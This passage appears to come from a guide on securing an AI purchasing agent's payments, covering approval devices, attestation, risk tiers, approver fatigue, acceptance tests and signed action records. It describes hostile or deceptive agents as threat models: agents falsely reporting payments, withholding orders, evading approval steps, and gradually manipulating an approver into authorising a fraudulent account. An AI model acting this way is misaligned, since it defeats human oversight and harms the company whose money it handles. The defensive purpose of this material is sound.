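The researchers prove that the conditions are sufficient by constructing a protocol for each combination. Suppose the device has a private screen but no reliable buttons. The bank sends it the payment, and the device shows the payment with a fresh code. The director types both into her laptop, which passes them back to the device. The device signs the payment only if the code is the one it created for that payment. The agent can read the code as she types it, but can't use it for anything else.

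These proofs assume that the cryptography is unbreakable and that the service is honest and carries out exactly what the human approved. They don't cover replay, so the payment message needs its own one-time number.

Breckenridge and colleagues also found in experiments that agents could get past several existing approval steps that relied on things within the agent's reach.

### Why the device must attest to its key

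Even when the user has a trustworthy device, the service needs evidence that it is dealing with that device. During enrolment the bank receives a public key, but it cannot tell from the key alone whether the director's phone created the matching private key in secure hardware or the agent created it in a file on her laptop.

Attestation provides the missing evidence. The manufacturer gives the device a key and certifies it. When the device creates a signing key for the director, it uses the manufacturer-certified key to sign a statement that the new key came from genuine hardware. The statement can also specify whether the new key can be exported and whether each use requires a fingerprint. The bank checks the statement with the manufacturer's public key, which is its trust anchor here. Enrolling in person on a clean computer gives the company some of the same assurance, but the bank can't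 rely on an enrollment it didn't witness.

The device also needs a trustworthy way to communicate with the director. Pressing a button only signals "yes", so a trusted screen must show what she is agreeing to. A security key without a screen relies on the laptop to show this, so the company should use such keys only on computers that no agent can control.

Breckenridge and colleagues distinguish a weak form of their guarantee, which assumes an honest human, from a strong form that holds even if the human tries to hand approval to the agent. The finance director might do this because she is tired of approving invoices, or because she wants to blame the agent later. The strong form requires that she can't copy the key out of the device or set the device to approve payments without her. She can still approve a bad payment, but she can't credibly claim afterwards that the agent approved it without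 her knowledge.

| Device | Honest director | Director who wants the agent to approve for her | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank token with its own screen and keypad (Wultra Talisman) | Works | Works | It shows the action, and its attested key can't leave the token |
| Ledger hardware wallet with a purpose-built app | Works | Works | It has the same properties |
| Android phone with a purpose-built app | Works | Works | The hardware requires a fingerprint or face for each signature |
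| Card reader issued by a bank | Works | Fails | She can leave her card in a reader connected to the computer and share the PIN |
| Security key without a screen | Fails | Fails | It can't show her what it is signing |
| Push-approval app, such as Duo Mobile | Fails | Fails | The service gets no proof that the app holds the key |
| Code from a text message, email or authenticator app | Fails | Fails | The agent may get the code, which doesn't name the action |

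Even the strong form assumes that the agent can't physically press a button, so a director could still delegate her approvals by building a machine to press it. She could also give the device to a colleague, and only a biometric check at every approval would prevent that.

### The Countersign prototype

Countersign is the researchers' own implementation, with apps for Android, iPhones and Ledger hardware wallets. Its core is small, at about 1,000 lines of code for the service and 150 for each app. On an Android phone, the director's approval would work like this:

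1. At enrolment, the phone creates a key in secure hardware. It sends the public key to the service with a certificate chain that leads to Google.
2. The service checks that the hardware holds the key, that every use needs a biometric, and that the genuine Countersign app created it.
3. When a payment needs approval, the app displays it, blocks other apps from drawing over the screen and checks that nothing covers its window.
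4. The director uses her fingerprint or face. The sensor reports to the secure hardware, so software on the phone can't imitate her.
5. The phone signs the exact text on the screen. The service checks the signature, along with a fresh statement from Google that the app and operating system are unmodified.

The weak point is the phone's screen. The secure hardware records that the fingerprint matched but not what the screen showed, so linking the fingerprint to the displayed message depends on an intact operating system. Android's Protected Confirmation feature used secure hardware to display the message and sign a hash of it. Android has since deprecated the feature, which was little used and costly to maintain.

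An attestation also describes the phone at an earlier moment, so if an attacker breaks into the operating system after it starts up, Google's statement may still show an unmodified system until the next restart. The iPhone version requires more trust, because Apple's service doesn't report whether someone has removed the phone's built-in restrictions and can't certify that the signing key requires a biometric. The Ledger version avoids most of these problems because the agent can't run code on the wallet, but the director has to carry another device.

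Countersign has no way to recover a lost key, because if the director could copy a backup of her key, she could also give it to an agent. If she loses her phone, she has to enrol again. The bank or gateway would also have to change its software to accept these approvals.

### Attesting to the agent's software

A company could also use attestation on the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests tying an agent's credentials to a hash of its current set-up, including the system prompt, model identifier, list of tools and memory. If the agent installs a new package or connects to another server, the hash changes, the credentials stop working and someone has to authorise the agent again.

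This would help against an agent that gradually acquires abilities nobody approved. It would do little against deception, because an agent running exactly the approved software can still be fooled by a forged email. It also would not expose a model that was hostile from the start, since the hash would still match that model. A purchasing agent's memory changes with every invoice, so the company would have to exclude the parts that change and leave them unchecked.

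### Why a second device made no difference in one study

In the tests by Kodathala and colleagues, a phone added no measurable protection over a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer, but the attacker never controlled that computer's display. The attacker in I-HITL does control it, and can show the director one payment while requesting another, so the test results don't contradict the theory.

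For the purchasing company, security depends on the computer the director uses to approve payments. If the purchasing agent runs on a server and can't access her laptop, a trusted page on the laptop may be adequate for small payments. If she also has an assistant that operates her laptop, she should approve payments on a different device. A phone is a poor substitute if an assistant can read its screen and tap buttons, unless the approval needs a biometric that software can't supply.

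### What no provenance scheme fixes

An agent can do harm through actions its principal has permitted. Suppose the director signs a standing instruction to buy office supplies from approved suppliers, up to 200,000 euros a year. A hostile agent could choose the most expensive approved supplier every time, and every purchase would trace back to a genuine instruction. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a gateway of this kind, acknowledges that a series of individually authorised calls can add up to harm that no single call would reveal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* compared ten families of security mechanisms and found that, at best, they only partly limit such combined effects. Budgets and narrow orders reduce the possible loss, but they also reduce what the agent can do unsupervised.

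An agent can also ignore an order or carry it out badly. If it holds the director's payment order until the order expires at 17:00, the order becomes void and the supplier goes unpaid. I-HITL allows the attacker to drop or delay any message, and leaves whoever builds the service to handle the consequences. The gateway can watch for delays by reading orders directly from the log and raising an alarm when one is about to expire without a payment. It should also receive holds and cancellations directly, because an agent that carried all the messages could deliver the director's genuine payment order and lose the accounts clerk's equally genuine request to stop it.

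False reports need a different remedy. The agent may tell the director that it has paid an invoice when it hasn't, either to deceive her or because the model made up a result without calling the tool. Signing the report would only prove who sent it. The company should get the facts directly from whoever holds them: the bank for payments, the warehouse for deliveries and the supplier for its account number.

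An agent's explanations can still be useful if they can only make a check stricter. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), the agent states what an action will do, and a server compares that statement with facts it already holds. A contradiction blocks the action and an uncertain answer sends it for review, but a good explanation never grants permission. The server let through none of the 96 serious contradictions in the tests. However, Zhu and Wang wrote the test cases themselves, and the method depends on the server's facts being right. For example, if a supplier's record already contains a thief's account, an explanation that names that account will match the record.

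Finally, the agent may persuade the approver. It could spend weeks sending the director accurate summaries, then mention that the supplier is changing banks and is upset about late payments. When the approval card arrives, it accurately shows the new account number on a genuine device, and she approves. I-HITL explicitly doesn't address whether people understand what they approve or just accept every request. A trusted display can ensure that she sees the account number in the request, but she needs information that didn't come through the agent to judge whether the account belongs to the supplier.

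## Running the scheme and testing that it works

The finance director can find out who owns a new account by asking someone other than the agent. That takes time, which she won't have if she also has to approve every catalogue search, so the company has to decide which of the agent's actions need a person's attention.

### Matching the check to the damage

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a university lecture on agent permissions, sorts actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo them. Its five tiers run from reading, which needs no approval, to deleting data, which needs two people or an emergency procedure. For the purchasing agent, the tiers might look like this:

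| Action | Can the company undo it? | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Read a supplier's catalogue | Nothing to undo | None, with a read-only login |
| Match an invoice to an order | Yes, in its own records | None, but the system keeps the old version |
| Ask a supplier about a delivery | No, but it does little harm | Staff read a sample each week |
| Order goods for up to 5,000 euros | Usually, by cancelling | Signed order from the ordering system, and a budget |
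| Pay an invoice to an account on file | Only if the supplier refunds it | The director's signed and logged order, and a two-hour hold above 10,000 euros |
| Change a supplier's bank details | The record yes, the money perhaps not | Signed order from the head of procurement, a call to the supplier and a second approver |

The company should rate an action by what it makes possible. If someone changes bank details, an administrator can restore the old number in a minute, but the next payment may already have gone to a thief.

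Fixed rules in the gateway should assign the tier. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns against relying for this on a language model that has read the same untrusted content as the request, because hidden text could cause it to rate a payment as low-risk. The company could let a model move an action to a stricter tier but never to a looser one.

The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in other countries advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Under that advice, the purchasing agent would match invoices and leave payments to staff. CyberScoop reports that the agencies also say a person should approve high-impact actions, and that system designers should decide which actions those are.

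### What approvals cost in time

Suppose the agent takes 400 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one. Approving all of them takes 200 minutes, while approving only the riskiest 5%, or 20 actions, takes 10 minutes. Thirty seconds is enough to compare an amount with an invoice but not to phone a supplier. A single ten-minute call would raise the time spent on those 20 actions from 10 minutes to about 20.

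The other 380 actions go ahead without prior review. If the rules put a harmful action in the wrong tier, nobody will stop it. Reviewing ten of the 380 at random each evening would take another five minutes and reveal common mistakes in the rules, though probably not rare ones.

Having a person review every action could also be less safe than having them review only the riskiest ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then gets 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one until, from the 65th on, they catch only 20% of dangerous actions. When this reviewer saw all 125 actions in the test, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when they saw only the riskiest 64%. These results depend on how quickly the reviewer tires, which Turan assumed and did not measure in people.

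### How carefully people read approval requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

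An automatic check by a language model blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for that check, and the testers had less at stake than people working on their own projects, but the result supports letting a model stop payments, in addition to the human approvals. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's requests to run individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. They may read plans more carefully because a plan appears less often and contains more information. This is a reason for the purchasing company to show the director one weekly payment run, with every payee and amount, instead of thirty separate requests.

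Many experienced users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That can work for code, which a programmer can often restore from an earlier version, but stepping in after a bank transfer may be too late.

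Many accidents also involve automatic approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that users were less protected when they set rules in advance than when they decided on each action. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who decided on each action blocked about 60% of those seven, while people who first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action blocked about 40%. The rules group set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested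 actions that ran. Yan added participants to the rules group late in the study, so the assignment was not fully random.

The company's register avoids this problem where it settles whether a request is allowed. The finance director has no entry for changing bank details, so a tired employee doesn't have to decide whether to refuse such a request from her.

A high approval rate is also poor evidence that people trust the agent. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. A program that learned from those clicks would grant more permissions because its users were tired. If the company allows standing approvals, it should follow AWS in limiting each one to a specific operation, making it revocable, and either excluding high-risk actions or requiring people to reconfirm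 them at set intervals.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest planting known errors among real requests to see whether approvers catch them. An approver who misses one could take a break, change duties or be retrained. They also suggest checking whether people take longer over complicated requests, and not letting anyone approve a request they benefit from. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to rate staff. The purchasing company could reduce that risk by giving managers only team totals.

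### When an approver or a log is unavailable

UT Austin tells developers never to treat an unavailable approver as permission. Otherwise a thief could simply wait until the treasurer was on a plane. For a change of bank details, the gateway could do the following:

1. It sends the request to one eligible approver.
2. If that person doesn't answer within 30 minutes, it cancels the request and picks someone else from the same list.
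3. If nobody answers before the order expires, it refuses the change and tells the head of procurement why.
4. It records "no answer" separately from "refused", because a refusal ends the request for good.

The substitute must meet the same conditions as the first approver. Passing the request up to a senior manager would weaken the check if that manager could also edit the register.

If the transparency log is down, new orders can't get receipts and have to wait. If the gateway can't save records of its own actions, it could still make payments, but nobody could later reconstruct what it had done. The US government's standard control for this second failure, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, calls for a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced service unless another way of logging exists. Open Security Architecture lists such a backup as a further measure.

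If the log fails, the purchasing agent can keep reading catalogues while the gateway refuses payments and changes to supplier records. Before payments resume, someone should compare the bank statement with the last saved records, in case a payment went out just as the log failed.

### When someone may have stolen a key

The first sign of a stolen key may be an alert about an order the director never signed. As with a missing security key, the person on duty then suspends the key, holds its unpaid orders, calls the bank about its payments and enrols a replacement in person. The hold must include orders the harness has already accepted. Anyone in the register may ask for the suspension, since a false alarm causes only a delay. Someone should also check for other changes the thief could have made, such as a new key, a new phone number or a higher limit.

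Thieves can also steal keys that belong to software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say this is easier when keys never change, when several agents share them, or when nobody protects them properly. If a thief takes the purchasing agent's key, the other agents must reject every handover signed with it, and the company should reinstall the agent from a clean copy.

The gateway's keys matter most because a thief who has them may be able to pay money out and falsify the records. If they are stolen, the company should first change the bank credentials, then treat any gateway records made after the last point an outside party confirmed as unproven.

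### Emergency payments

Sometimes waiting does harm, for example when a supplier will stop a vital delivery that afternoon. Security engineers call an emergency override for such cases a break-glass procedure, after the glass over a fire alarm. UT Austin requires stronger identification for an override than for a normal approval, as well as logging and a later review.

The purchasing company could have two authorised people come to the office, where a colleague who knows them confirms who they are. They then log in to the bank with their own hardware keys and make the payment without the agent. The payment can be up to 50,000 euros and must go to an account already on file. Everyone in the register gets an alert, and the next working day someone who wasn't involved checks the payment against the invoice.

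The override must never cover new bank details. The thief who forged the message in the director's name asked for payment the same day, and relaxing the rules for urgent requests would make that fraud easier. If staff use the override every week, the normal procedure is probably too slow.

### Acceptance tests

Before the agent handles real money, the company should check that the scheme rejects the instructions it is meant to reject. It can run the tests on a copy of the accounting system connected to a test account at the bank.

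| Test | What the tester sends | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Expired order | A genuine, unused order one hour after its expiry | Refused: "expired" |
| Repeated order | A second copy of an order already accepted | Refused: "already used", with one payment in total |
| Altered amount | A signed order for 4,800 euros, changed to 48,000 | Refused: "bad signature" |
| Order for another agent | A valid order addressed to a subsidiary's agent | Refused: "wrong agent" |
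| Revoked issuer | A new order from someone removed from the register that morning | Refused: "unknown issuer" |
| Action differs from the approved one | After approval of a payment to the account ending in 17, a request to pay the one ending in 71 | Refused: "differs from approval", with an alert |

Each test order should have only one fault. If the expired order also named the wrong agent, the harness would refuse it even with a broken expiry check. The tester must also send ordinary valid orders and confirm that they are paid, because a harness that refused everything would pass all six tests.

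The tester should check the test account to confirm that no money moved, because a refusal message isn't enough evidence. The last test must go straight to the gateway, since a compromised agent would not use the harness. The tester should also send two copies of one order at the same time, switch off the log, and leave an approval request unanswered.

Another test changes something after approval, such as the supplier's record, before the payment is made. The gateway should refuse the payment and ask for a new approval. In the UT Austin lecture, the program checks again, just before it acts, that everything the approver relied on is still true. Approvals in the lecture also expire after 15 minutes. The purchasing company would need a longer limit for payments that it holds for two hours, which makes the second check more important.

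The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the software or the rules. A few times a year it should also send the live agent a forged message from the finance director with a new account number. The account should be one the company owns, so that the 48,000 euros aren't lost if the payment goes through.

### Counting genuine orders that the scheme refuses

A scheme that blocks too many real orders will drive staff to work around it. The rate to watch is

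```
wrong refusals = genuine orders refused / all genuine orders
```

Someone has to check with the issuer whether each refused order was genuine, and then find the cause. It might be a software fault, or a time limit so short that the order expired while the director was in a meeting. The count should include orders that staff gave up on and paid through the bank by hand, or the rate will seem to improve as people stop using the scheme.

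Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for an automatic check on a coding agent. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real ones. A slower second stage rechecked the actions the first had flagged, which cut the figure to 0.4%. At that rate, an agent that takes 400 actions a day would have one or two wrongly refused. But the share of unauthorised actions that got through, measured on 52 real cases, rose from 6.6% to 17%. The company should always report wrong refusals together with missed forgeries, because either figure alone would be misleading.

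In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite its history. A signed manifest leaves less room for that mistake because it names the exact action.

### Why a perfect score on a small test says little

Suppose the scheme refuses all 50 forged orders in a test. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

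```
(1 − p)^50 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058
```

The scheme could therefore still let through about 6% of such forgeries. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the company needs about 300 trials without a failure, and to show that it is below 0.1%, about 3,000.

Repeating a test adds less evidence than running a new, independent one. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks succeeded against its newest models with the automatic check on. If the 720 attacks were independent, the true success rate would be at most about 0.4%. But the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way, there are effectively only 72 trials, and the limit is about 4%.

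The same applies to conventional code, which will refuse the same expired order every time. Testers learn more from trying different orders, such as ones with expiry times in other time zones or ones that are one second past the limit. The formula also assumes that the test orders resemble the ones an attacker would send, but an attacker will look for a kind that nobody tested.

### Signed records of what the agent did

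A signed order shows what the director wanted. To find out what happened, investigators need a record of each action, signed by the gateway and not by the agent. For the 48,000-euro payment it could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "action-record.1",
  "number": 18204,
  "previous": "a91c...04",
  "time": "2026-12-03T11:02:17Z",
  "agent": "purchasing-agent-01",
  "order": "5d3e...b8",
  "action": "e07a...31",
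  "rules": "44bd...9f",
  "decision": "allow",
  "stage": "completed",
  "bank_reference": "P-771204"
}
```

The order field contains the hash of the director's signed manifest, and the action field contains the hash of the payment that the gateway sent. A third hash identifies the rules in force at the time. The gateway writes one record before it pays and another when the bank replies. If it crashes in between, the second record is missing, so staff know to check with the bank. The gateway also records refusals, because a run of them may be the first sign of an attack.

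*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes a standard format for such records. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check a record offline, and each record can include the hash of the previous one. The draft expired in October 2026 and had no working group behind it. It also defines a hash for matching two systems' records of the same action. That hash covers the agent, the type of action, the permission needed and the time, but not the amount or the account, so two records could match even if one was for 480 euros and the other for 48,000. The purchasing company should match records on the hash of the full payment instead.

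After an incident, investigators should start from the bank statement, since neither the agent nor the gateway writes it. They look up each payment's record by its bank reference, use the order hash to find the manifest, and verify the signature with the register that was in force that day. Suppose 48,000 euros went to the account ending in 71:

| What they find | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A record, and a signed order for the account ending in 71 | A thief used the director's key, or someone deceived her |
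| A record, but the signed order names the account ending in 17 | The gateway was faulty or compromised |
| A record, but no signed order | The gateway's rules let an unsigned payment through |
| No record | Someone paid without the gateway, or deleted the record |

Programs should do most of this matching. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face and took roughly 17,600 actions in five days. Zorz (2026) calculates in *Halo-record* that a person reading one action a minute would need twelve days without a break to read them all. Brian Kuan, a software developer Zorz interviewed, says Hugging Face said it could retrieve only some of the agent's logs.

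### Who should hold the records

The people who run the agent and the gateway should not be able to change the records. In the purchasing company, the internal audit team could run the record store and let the gateway add entries but not edit or delete them. The director should be able to read every entry made under her name, so that she can dispute any of them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats being able to contest an action afterwards as a basic requirement, along with tracing the action to a person and keeping it within what that person delegated.

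Linking each record to the previous one exposes later edits but not missing entries. As Zorz explains, an operator can delete an embarrassing day's records and recalculate the chain, and the file will still pass every check. To detect this, someone outside the company, such as its auditor, should regularly store the number of records and the latest hash. Kuan, who wrote the logging tool that Zorz describes, hopes to sell this service, but any independent party can do it. An action that the gateway never recorded will still go unnoticed in the log, because it leaves no gap in the numbering, and only the bank statement will reveal it.

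Complete and unaltered records can still mislead. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action carries the trusted agent's identity. Similarly, a payment ordered with the director's stolen key produces the same records as one she ordered herself, so investigators have to ask her whether she ordered it.
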